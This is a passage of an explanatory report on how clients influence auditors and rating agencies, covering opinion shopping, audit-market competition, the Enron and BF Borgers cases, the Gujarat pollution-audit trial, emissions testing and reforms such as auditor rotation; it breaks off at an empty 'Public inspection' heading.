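*The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes* (2025) found that American companies with aggressive accounting were more likely to change auditors when they received favourable opinions, which suggests that a clean opinion does not remove the incentive to switch. Research that looks only at companies with bad opinions would miss these changes.

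*An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* offers a more innocent explanation for favourable reports after a switch. In its model, the current auditor knows how difficult and risky a company is to audit, but a rival bidding for the work does not. The rival is therefore more likely to win the difficult clients, a problem economists call the winner's curse. These clients' errors are easier to miss, so a company may receive a better report than it deserves without having looked for a lenient auditor.

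Under the model, companies should also pay lower audit fees on average after switching. Choi and colleagues found that companies paid more after a shopping switch, which makes the winner's curse a less likely explanation for those cases. But the higher fees do not prove that companies were paying for leniency, because an auditor who recognised a risky client would also charge more.

### What the predictions can miss

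Lennox's method compares the audit report a company received with a model's estimate of the report a different auditor would have given it. The comparison is only as reliable as that estimate.

That estimate could be wrong if new auditors accept companies with a going-concern warning only when they expect the companies to recover. Many of those companies would then get a clean report, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the improvement to the change of auditor. Controlling for a company's finances may not solve the problem, because managers and auditors know things about its prospects that are not in the researchers' data.

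Last year's opinion also makes dismissals hard to interpret. A company that received a bad opinion has more to gain from switching, according to the model, but its managers may dismiss the auditor simply because they are angry. The predicted gap would then seem to explain the dismissal even if nobody had thought about the next report. Newton and colleagues did not control for the previous internal-control opinion when they tested whether the gap predicted dismissals, and Choi and colleagues did not control for the previous going-concern warning in their equivalent test.

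The timing of dismissals helps to answer this objection. Lennox found that shopping was linked to dismissals late in the financial year, when managers would have had a better idea of the coming opinion, and Newton and colleagues found the same. Managers who are angry about last year's report have no reason to wait that long.

The method can also miss catering, such as when an auditor drops a warning because the client threatens to leave. The company then gets a clean report without changing auditor, and the auditor's leniency becomes part of the model's estimate of how retained auditors normally behave. The company may count as a shopper because it stayed, but the estimates do not show how many warnings such threats prevented.

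## Rivalry among audit firms and the quality of audits

A client's threat to leave is more credible when other audit firms are eager for the work. For most of the twentieth century, professional rules kept American accountants from competing openly for clients. After those rules ended, senior accountants complained that commercial pressure was weakening professional standards. Researchers have since tested whether audits are worse where audit firms compete more, and their results conflict.

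### How American auditors came to compete

In the early 1920s the American Institute of Accountants, the profession's national body, banned most advertising, according to the Journal of Accountancy. It also banned contingent fees, which depend on the outcome of the accountant's work. Later rules forbade members to bid against each other on price or to approach another firm's clients uninvited. A company could still change auditors, but it had to find a new one itself and could not easily compare prices.

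*How the U.S. Accounting Profession Got Where It Is Today* (Zeff, 2003) describes how the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, forced the profession to repeal its bans on bidding and solicitation. The bidding ban ended in 1972, the advertising ban in 1978 and the solicitation ban in 1979.

Adjusted for inflation, audit fees stayed flat or fell slightly during the 1980s, according to the GAO, Congress's audit agency. The large firms grew by selling other services. The SEC estimated that consulting and similar work brought in about half of the five largest firms' American revenue in 1999, compared with 13 percent in 1981.

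In 1980 the Institute's outgoing chairman warned that competitive pressure had made some members "intensely commercial". Five years later one of its committees said the profession was "on the brink of a crisis of confidence". Doron notes in *Revisiting the Antitrust Investigations into the U.S. Accounting Profession 1966-1990* that critics often blame the antitrust investigations for the more competitive atmosphere. But these complaints came from a profession that had just lost its protection from competition, so they are weak evidence that audits got worse.

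*Audit Market Concentration and Audit Quality* (Kallapur, Sankaraguruswamy and Zang, 2010) reviews two studies of the bans that point in different directions. Jeter and Shaw (1995) found that auditors were more likely to qualify their opinions once firms could solicit clients, which suggests that they had become stricter. Hackenbrack and colleagues (2000) found that where rules restricted bidding, clients hired larger and more specialised auditors and more often won recognition for excellent reporting. Both could be right, because solicitation may help a company find a better auditor, while bidding puts pressure on the price.

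### Low-balling

An auditor low-balls when it charges a new client less than the first audit costs. American regulators worried in the 1970s that such an auditor would then have to keep the client happy long enough to recover the loss. In *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, DeAngelo (1981) agreed that the auditor has a stake in keeping the client, but argued that the low bid does not create that stake.

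Suppose a company needs three annual audits. Each costs the auditor $1 million, and the first costs another $300,000 because the auditor has to get to know the company. A rival that took over after the first year would also have to spend that $300,000, so it would need to charge at least $2.3 million for the last two audits, or $1.15 million each. The existing auditor can therefore charge that much without losing the client. Competing firms know this, so they bid down the first year's fee until the fees for all three years just cover their costs.

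| Year | Fee | Cost | Profit or loss | Profit still to come at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 | −$300,000 | $300,000 |
| 2 | $1,150,000 | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 3 | $1,150,000 | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $0 |

At the end of the first year, the finance director wants the auditor to accept an inflated value for unsold stock and threatens to change audit firms. If the auditor refuses and the company leaves, the auditor loses $300,000 of expected profit. Keeping that profit is part of the auditor's gain from being lenient (g in the honesty condition).

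DeAngelo argues that the first-year loss has already happened, whatever the auditor does next. If a rule made auditors charge at least $1.3 million for the first audit, a rival would still face the start-up cost in the second year, so the existing auditor could still charge $1.15 million and would have the same $300,000 to lose. The rule would make the first audit more expensive without making the auditor more independent. The later profits are what threaten independence, and firms compete for them by bidding low on the first audit.

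An auditor that is lenient with one client also risks losing others. In a companion paper of the same year, DeAngelo argued that larger audit firms have more to lose from a scandal. If leniency has a 5 percent chance of coming to light and the firm would then lose half its other business, honesty is more profitable only if the firm expects at least $12 million in future profit from its other clients, the equivalent of 40 clients like this one.

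More competition could make the auditor more honest or less. If a rival needed only $100,000 to learn the business, the existing auditor would have only $100,000 at stake, but the company could more easily carry out its threat to switch. Kallapur and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Chaney and colleagues (2003) with the same ambiguous result. Competition makes each client less profitable, so the auditor loses less if telling the truth drives one away, but it also makes a disappointed client more likely to leave.

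British evidence fits the fee pattern in the example. Audit firms told the Competition Commission that they needed perhaps two to three years to understand a complex company fully. Companies that put their audit out to tender or changed auditors paid less on average at first, but the saving wore off over about three years. However, the Commission did not find enough evidence that the Big Four used especially low prices to take clients from smaller firms.

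### Arthur Andersen and Enron

DeAngelo's argument about size treats an audit firm as a single decision-maker, but a partner or a local office may depend on one client far more than the whole firm does. Enron, an energy company based in Houston, paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other services. The total was about half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a very large client for the Houston office.

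In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to notes of the meeting, they were uneasy about Enron's accounting and thought its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept the client. That November, Enron admitted it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt in December. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had long since lost its clients.

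Enron is a poor example of the effects of competition among auditors, though it is often used as one. Andersen had been its auditor for 16 years, and there is little sign that another firm was bidding for the audit. The case is better evidence of what can happen when an audit office depends on one growing client. Rivals mattered only indirectly, since Enron would have had little to threaten Andersen with if it could not have switched firms.

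Consulting made the dependence worse, because services other than the audit brought in more than half the fees. But an audit worth $25 million a year would have been hard to give up even without the other services, so the case cannot show that consulting was decisive.

The SEC had tried to separate auditing from most consulting shortly before Enron failed, but did not succeed. According to a Cato Institute article, this was mainly because it lacked evidence that consulting compromised auditors. It settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work, which is how Enron's fees became public.

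After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also gave a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the power to punish auditors of listed companies, as Public Accountant's *Lasting legacy* recounts. Much of the academic literature suggested that the limits on consulting had a weak basis. But Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando argued that earlier studies were designed in a way that biased them against finding a problem, and reported stronger evidence that dependence on consulting fees mattered.

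Andersen's treatment of Enron was not typical of how audit offices treated large clients. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) found that among potentially distressed companies, an office's larger clients were more likely to receive going-concern warnings. Larger clients in general also had smaller accruals, which leave less room to manipulate profits. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors were protecting their reputations. A large client's failure attracts more attention, so a bad audit is more likely to be exposed, and in most cases that risk may outweigh the larger fee.

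Exposure also seems to hurt the office responsible more than the rest of the firm. Chaney and Philipich (2002), cited by Kallapur and colleagues, found that news of the shredding hurt the share prices of companies audited by Andersen's Houston office more than those of the firm's other clients.

### Comparing cities and countries

Mergers had already reduced the eight largest audit firms to five, and Andersen's collapse left four. Regulators began to worry that there was too little competition. Researchers compared cities and countries to find out whether audits were worse where fewer firms shared the market.

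The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and four firms of equal size score 0.25. Four firms with shares of 55, 25, 10 and 10 percent score 0.385.

Kallapur and colleagues calculated this index from audit fees in American metropolitan areas and compared it with 27,756 annual accounts from 2000 to 2006. They measured audit quality mainly by the size of companies' discretionary accruals, the part of profit that depends on judgement. Accruals were smaller in more concentrated cities, which suggests that audits were better where fewer firms competed. The result held for accruals that raised profits and for those that lowered them. The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, which came just as Andersen disappeared, could not easily explain it, because the comparisons were made within the same year.

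The effect was small. Among the 40 cities where all five of the largest firms had clients, the index averaged 0.315 in the less populous cities and 0.245 in the most populous. By the study's main estimate, that gap corresponds to a difference in accruals of about 0.26 percent of a company's assets, compared with median accruals of 5.3 percent of assets. Kallapur and colleagues considered it premature to base policy on their results.

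Accruals are also an indirect measure, because a company can have large ones for sound business reasons. A restatement, in which a company corrects its accounts, is more direct evidence that an audit missed something. Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013), in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, found that American companies were more likely to restate their accounts in cities where auditors competed more. This agrees with the accruals result and with a later finding by Newton and colleagues that companies shopped more for audit opinions in competitive markets.

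Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012) found the opposite in American cities. The Big Four gave their clients more freedom to adjust profits to meet or beat analysts' forecasts where they held a larger share of the market. Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013) describe that study in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* They examined two kinds of concentration separately: the Big Four's combined share of the market, which regulators' reports had focused on, and how unevenly the four firms divide that share.

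In data from 42 countries between 1999 and 2007, the Big Four's combined market share was unrelated to how unevenly that share was split among them. Where the combined share was larger, the firms' clients had smaller accruals, reported losses more often and recognised losses sooner, all signs of stricter audits. Where one or two of the four dominated, all three measures were worse.

The second result is more relevant to rivalry. Large companies can seldom use a firm outside the Big Four, so their choice depends on how many of the four could take the work. Francis and colleagues point out that if one firm dominates, a smaller rival may not have enough spare staff to bid for its largest clients. Gunn, Kawada and Michas, in *Audit market concentration, audit fees, and audit quality*, report that audit fees rise with concentration within the Big Four, as one would expect if clients had fewer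 real alternatives.

Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?* reports on a study by Ciconte, who looked for large-company markets with little competition among audit firms and found no problem with the audits there. Ciconte's explanation is that auditors in these markets can develop more skill. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to expect that adding firms alone would improve audits, but some reason to worry when one or two firms dominate.

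### Why concentration is a poor measure of rivalry

Concentration describes how a market is divided among firms, not how hard they compete. In Britain the Big Four have audited nearly all large listed companies for years. If a rule forces those companies to invite bids more often, rivalry increases even if every firm's market share, and therefore the Herfindahl index, stays the same.

Concentration can also result from good auditing rather than cause it. If one firm in a city does better work and attracts more clients, the city's audit market becomes more concentrated as its audits improve. Kallapur and colleagues tried to rule this out by predicting concentration from outside factors, and still found better accounts in cities with more concentrated audit markets.

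A further problem is that audit firms compete for staff as well as clients. Job advertisements show that offices in places with few other employers of auditors demand higher skills and more effort for similar or slightly lower pay. These offices' clients restate their accounts less often and have smaller accruals. Audits in a city dominated by a few firms may therefore be better because auditors have little choice of employer, rather than because clients have little choice of audit firm.

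Kallapur and colleagues defend the measure. They note that the economist John Sutton, a leading critic of using concentration to compare industries, accepts it for comparing places within one industry. They also checked whether fees were higher in concentrated cities, as they should be if competition is weaker there. Fees were clearly higher on two of their three measures, but the result was weak on the third, which, like the study's main index, was based on audit fees. Francis and colleagues draw no conclusion about competition from their figures.

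### Whom British auditors compete to please

As a regulator, the Competition Commission could ask for documents and interview the people who choose auditors, which researchers with public data can't do. It did both in its inquiry into the audits of the 350 largest companies on the London market, and found two faults that at first seem contradictory.

It found too little competition over price and quality. Changing auditors takes a lot of managers' time, a new auditor may miss things in its early years, and a company cannot judge an audit before buying it. Smaller firms also struggled to win large clients because they could not show experience of similar work. Some loan agreements required the borrower to use a Big Four auditor.

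The inquiry also found that, where audit firms did compete, they competed to satisfy managers rather than shareholders. Both groups want auditors to find serious errors, but managers, who have strong influence over auditors, sometimes want the accounts to look better than they should or to match what investors expect. The inquiry accepted that auditors worry about their reputations and that audit committees and regulators watch them, but it was not convinced that these checks were enough to make auditors put shareholders first.

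Fixing only the first fault could make the second worse, because auditors at greater risk of losing a client would have more reason to please its managers. The Commission therefore both ordered companies to invite bids for their audits at least every ten years and gave audit committees more control over the auditor.

The inquiry is convincing about whom auditors have reason to please, but less convincing about how many audits suffered. It said that managers and auditors generally tried to do their jobs well, and it had no objective measure for comparing audits. Official inspections had found some auditors too ready to accept what managers told them, and the inquiry acknowledged that shareholders would not easily detect this.

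### BF Borgers

Hundreds of small listed companies use auditors much smaller than the Big Four. One of these auditors, BF Borgers, had hardly been doing audits. The SEC (2024) accused the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, of a fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023.

The firm had 369 clients whose filings used its work, and at least 75 percent of those filings relied on audits or reviews that broke the required standards. On Borgers's instructions, staff copied working papers from clients' previous audits and changed the dates. The papers described planning meetings that never took place and recorded reviews that nobody did. The firm and its owner paid $14 million in penalties and accepted permanent bans from auditing companies that file with the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

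The SEC charged the firm with misleading its clients about the quality of its work. It did not allege that clients had asked for lenient opinions, so this was not catering in the usual sense. The SEC did not blame price competition either, but copying old papers costs far less than doing an audit, so a firm that does this can undercut careful rivals and still make a profit. A small company that needs a signed report mainly to meet its legal obligations may have little reason to question a low fee. Price competition is dangerous in such a market because neither the client nor the investor sees what work the auditor has skipped.

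### Audit regulation in late 2026

American regulators are loosening audit regulation in some respects while enforcement continues. In November 2026 the SEC approved changes to the PCAOB's standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The standard takes effect on 15 December. The PCAOB had proposed dropping parts of the 2024 rules, including one that made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

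The PCAOB has removed 97 audit firms from its register, the largest group it has ever removed at once (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). It has also divided its enforcement staff into five units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). One unit deals with firms in the global networks and another with firms outside them, which face different commercial pressures.

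The British government has scrapped a bill that would have replaced the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the audit regulator, with a more powerful body, so the FRC remains in charge. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says in *Prepare for 2026* (2026) that other changes are still on the agenda. In June the FRC gave itself a wider range of responses to poor audits, according to Umesh (2026) in *FRC updates UK audit enforcement rules with wider resolution options*.

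The FRC's annual review now assesses firms' management and internal systems as well as individual audits (FRC, 2026). The July review found that audit quality was improving but uneven (Umesh, 2026).

The U.K. government has turned its attention to the cost of company reporting, which it promised in September to cut (Prickett, 2026, *U.K. promises corporate reporting reforms will slash compliance costs*). In December, ICAEW warned that the reforms would succeed only if they encouraged investment without weakening trust in British business (Umesh, 2026, *Corporate reporting reforms must protect business trust, ICAEW warns*).

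## Safeguards that change who chooses, who pays and who checks

A client has influence over an auditor or rating agency because it chooses the firm and pays the fee, and because outsiders can seldom repeat the work to check whether it was honest. Reformers have tried to change each of these three conditions. If the client can't dismiss the intermediary or withhold its fee, the intermediary has less to gain from leniency (g in the honesty condition). Having someone else repeat the work raises the chance that leniency is discovered (p). A randomised trial with pollution auditors in India changed all three conditions at once, and it is the best evidence that such reforms can work.

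### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered the most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strip dishonest auditors of their certificates. Yet taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

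Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
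- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows how many readings of particulate matter (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

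| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Engineers' readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of these readings as above the limit, while the engineers reported 59 percent. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant complying. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent.

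The new system changed how the same auditors reported, rather than attracting more honest ones. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28 percent.

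This result is less certain than the effect on reporting. Water pollution fell, but air pollution showed no clear change. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Honest reports gave the worst polluters more reason to cut pollution, because the board usually closed plants or cut off their power, or threatened to, when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. It seldom took either step for a modest violation.

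Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. Plants could still avoid scrutiny by not filing an audit. Around 30 percent filed none in a given year, and under the old system the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file.

### Why the trial cannot separate its parts

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or re-measurement would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work without the others. Auditors could take higher pay without doing more work if nobody checked them. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a firm known for leniency would keep winning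 business despite occasional checks.

The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began in the second year. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses mattered, although auditors also learned how accurate their first-year readings had been, which alone might have made them more careful.

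Re-measurement may have improved audit reports even where plants still chose and paid their auditors. After engineers visited one of an audit firm's plants under this old system, the firm's reports on plants under that system became more accurate. Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative because they did not randomise the timing of the visits to test the effect.

### What the regulator kept

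*Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the trial, describes what happened next. The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, which they did not get until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But as of 2019 the board had not introduced on-site re-measurement, and its officials read the audit reports instead. A former official said the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later.

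Gujarat therefore adopted an untested combination. Plants could no longer choose their auditor or bargain over the fee, but the state left out the check that was supposed to make bribery risky. The trial's 80 percent reduction in false reports may not carry over to this weaker version.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on the Gujarat model but changed nothing, partly because they had no existing system of outside auditors to reform. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors and leave fees to later guidelines. But the rules also include any audit assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's tasks. If regulators accept such audits as proof of compliance, owners will again be able to choose their auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit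 Rules, 2025* also warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could damage the auditors' credibility.

### Limiting the number of rivals

New York State fixes the price of vehicle emissions tests, much as the Gujarat trial fixed the price of audits. But drivers can choose among thousands of private garages, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in that choice. Since a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, it has more reason to attract them by passing their cars.

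In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. A garage received $11 for a test in most of the state and about $27 around New York City, but could earn far more from repairs in later years. Drivers whose cars had failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Each additional rival garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for neighbourhood and the car's mileage, age, make and model. About 7 percent of cars failed, so an extra rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had about three times this effect, and there was little sign that rivals beyond the sixth raised the pass rate further.

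Competition had a larger effect where garages had more to gain from leniency or could cheat more easily:

| Tests compared | Effect of one more nearby garage on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| Cars built in 1996–2000, with an easier test to manipulate | +0.25 points |
| Cars built from 2001, with a stricter test | About zero |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 points |
| Established garages | +0.07 points |
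| Ordinary cars | +0.11 points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garage | No clear effect |

The best evidence of cheating is the difference in pass rates between older and newer cars. A mechanic can clear a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets several indicators, which take many miles of driving to recover. The test allowed two unset indicators on cars built up to 2000 and only one on later cars, so the trick worked less often on those. Newer cars are also in better condition, which leaves less for a garage to hide, but Bennett and colleagues found that pass rates dropped abruptly for cars built in 2001, the first year under the stricter limit.

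They also looked at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a telephone company. These garages had no customers to lose, and their estimated pass rate was about 0.8 points lower for each garage nearby, a bigger effect than at ordinary garages and in the opposite direction. This supports the view that having more garages nearby does not by itself raise pass rates, but it also suggests that areas with many garages differ from others in ways the study did not fully capture.

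A regulator could license fewer garages, but the benefit would probably be small. Earlier studies of an older type of emissions test estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Removing a rival that accounts for one failure in 80 would leave most of this cheating in place. Drivers would also face longer journeys and queues, and those who wanted a lenient garage could travel further to find one. Making the test harder to manipulate seems more promising than limiting competition.

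### Changing only who pays

S&P's ratings rose after it began charging issuers in 1974. This is evidence against the issuer-pays model, but it does not show that having investors pay again would improve the quality of ratings today.

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a small agency that charges subscribers. Rapid Ratings gave earlier warning of defaults, while Moody's ratings changed less often. Who pays the agency may not explain all of this difference. Rapid Ratings relies on a statistical model of company accounts, whereas Moody's uses analysts and tries to avoid changes it might soon have to reverse. Some investors value that stability because a downgrade can force them to sell.

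When investors pay for ratings, subscribers can also once again pass them on to people who haven't paid. If an agency keeps its ratings secret to protect its income, small investors go without them. And some investors, such as life insurers trying to hold less capital, want generous ratings as much as the borrower does.

In the model by Wang and Xu, ratings are most accurate when a third party pays for them. Agencies no longer compete for a fee that goes to whichever offers the highest rating, so they gain nothing by exaggerating, and they still have reputations to protect. Wang and Xu assume that the third party does not care what the rating is. A government would be an awkward choice because it also sells bonds and may want to keep borrowing cheap for the country's banks and businesses. It would also have to decide which agencies deserved the money.

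### Changing only who chooses

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to stop issuers from choosing which agency gave a structured security its first rating. A board under the SEC, made up mostly of investor representatives, would assign the agency instead. The issuer would still pay, but it could not reward a lenient agency by hiring it again.

House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with a study in the final text of the Dodd-Frank Act. They told the SEC to adopt an assignment system after the study unless it found a better alternative. In December 2012, the SEC's staff reported on how the plan compared with several others, including ratings paid for by investors, and recommended a public discussion. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013 but never created the board.

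Opponents argued that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to improve their methods, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. The board could have reduced the first problem by giving more work to agencies with better records. But AAA securities seldom default, so it might have taken many years to tell which agencies were better. If the board had instead rewarded agencies for agreeing with one another, they would have had a reason to copy each other's mistakes.

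Issuers could also have got round the plan by buying further ratings from agencies of their choice and advertising the most favourable. But the assigned rating would still have been public, so investors would have seen at least one opinion that the issuer had not selected.

Nobody has tested assignment for credit ratings, but South Korea's financial regulator has long been able to assign auditors to certain companies, such as those with a history of accounting problems. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?*, found that companies with assigned auditors had smaller discretionary accruals than companies that chose their own. This fits the view that letting companies choose their auditors makes auditors lenient, although companies may also be more careful when they know the regulator is watching.

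South Korea has since extended the system. A listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must usually accept the regulator's choice for the next three. Companies have complained that assigned auditors charge more, which is to be expected when a client can't switch auditors. The Gujarat trial avoided this problem by setting the fee in advance.

### Up-front fees and full disclosure

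Bolton and colleagues recommend a less drastic reform. Issuers would still choose and pay the agency, but they would lose control over the result, since they would have to pay before the agency proposed a rating and every rating it produced would become public.

Each half of the proposal deals with a different problem. An agency paid up front keeps its fee even if it gives a low rating, so it has less reason to cater to the issuer. But the issuer could still hide that rating and publish a higher one from another agency. Compulsory disclosure prevents this shopping, but without up-front payment an agency might still promise a high rating to be hired.

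Even together, the two measures do not remove the hope of future business. In the earlier two-firm example, an agency gained 12 from leniency and faced an expected cost of 18. Up-front payment would remove the gain of 12, but if a disappointed client would take away later deals worth 20 to the agency, leniency would still be profitable. The reform is therefore likely to work better for issuers that sell bonds occasionally than for the large arrangers that dominated structured securities.

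New York's 2008 settlement, which introduced fees for preliminary ratings, covered only securities backed by home loans. Banks had almost stopped selling new ones by then, so it provides little evidence of how such fees would work in a busy market.

Issuers would have to pay for ratings they did not want, so they might seek fewer second opinions, including some that would have helped investors. They could also avoid disclosure, which would cover only ratings they had requested, by not asking for a rating until they were confident of the result. An arranger can run an agency's published model itself, as banks did with Moody's CDO method, and approach only the agencies whose models give a good result.

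### Making agencies liable

If outsiders could sue an agency for careless work, the agency would have more to lose from an inflated rating. The Dodd-Frank Act made such lawsuits easier to bring and gave the SEC more power to punish rating agencies. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) examines what happened to corporate bond ratings afterwards.

Ratings became lower but not more accurate. Agencies gave more false warnings, which are speculative-grade ratings for companies that do not default within the following year. Their downgrades also became less informative, as markets reacted less to them. Investors who lose money on a bond rated too high may sue, but those who avoid a sound bond because its rating is too low have no loss to claim. An agency worried about lawsuits can therefore protect itself by rating everyone more harshly, which costs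 less than better analysis but makes borrowing more expensive for sound companies.

The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Dimitrov and colleagues argue that Moody's and S&P had more valuable reputations to protect there, which fits Becker and Milbourn's view that competition from Fitch weakened the incentive to protect a reputation. But the law applied to all the agencies at once, so the researchers had to compare ratings before and after it, with a financial crisis in between. They adjusted for the business cycle and companies' finances but could not rule out that the crisis itself had made analysts more cautious.

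One part of the law ended an exemption that had protected rating agencies from being sued as experts over ratings quoted in a bond's offer documents. Within days, in July 2010, the large agencies avoided this liability by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings there. SEC rules required the documents for many asset-backed securities to include ratings, so issuers could not sell new securities of this kind to the public. The SEC quickly suspended the requirement and later made the suspension indefinite. Investors could still see the ratings elsewhere.

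### Compulsory changes of auditor

A limit on how long an auditor can serve one company reduces the future profit that the company can threaten to take away. Three former chairmen of the SEC supported such a limit when Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, as Duflo and colleagues note, but the act required only the partners in charge of an audit to rotate. The PCAOB considered requiring companies to change audit firms in 2011 but dropped the idea after strong opposition from companies and Congress. The European Union introduced this requirement in 2016, with a basic limit of ten years that member countries may extend if the company invites competing bids.

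Rotation can be expensive because every new auditor has to learn the client's business. In the earlier low-balling example, an audit cost $1 million a year, plus $300,000 in an auditor's first year. Keeping one firm for three years would cost an average of $1.1 million a year, while hiring a new firm every year would cost $1.3 million a year.

Italy has required auditor rotation since 1975, and *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) examines its effects there over a long period. New auditors worked more hours in their first year but charged less, then raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Companies' earnings figures were less reliable in the first three years after a change than later. These findings are evidence of rotation's drawbacks, but they do not show whether auditors would have been more lenient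 if they could have stayed indefinitely.

Rotation alone may not keep auditors honest. Before the trial in Gujarat, auditors had to leave a plant after three years, but false reports were still common because plants chose the replacements. An auditor that was lenient with one plant could expect to find work at the next. Rotation might even help a company that wants a more compliant auditor, since investors would have no reason to suspect a change that the law required.

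Choi and colleagues mention the opposite policy, making some companies keep their auditor, as another possible remedy for opinion shopping. A fixed term of several years would prevent a company from dismissing its auditor shortly before an unfavourable report. But it would also leave a company stuck with a poor auditor, and an auditor that could be reappointed might become more lenient as its term neared its end.

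### Audit committees

Giving the choice of auditor to independent directors is cheaper than giving it to a regulator, but the evidence that it makes audits more honest is mixed. According to Lennox's review, distressed companies were more likely to receive going-concern warnings if their audit committees were independent of management. One study found less fraud at companies with audit committees, but another found no such link. Some companies that had set up committees voluntarily rarely held meetings, which suggests they wanted the committees mainly for appearance.

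Managers who intend to be honest may be more willing to appoint independent directors, so an independent committee may be a sign of good accounts rather than their cause. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers a better test because it made independent committees compulsory for listed companies and put them in charge of hiring the auditor. Choi and colleagues still found opinion shopping between 2004 and 2012. They suggest that managers may keep their influence by having the company appoint committee members who will support their preferred auditor. Lennox's finding that independent directors tended to leave after apparently opposing an auditor's dismissal points to the same weakness.

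### Public inspection

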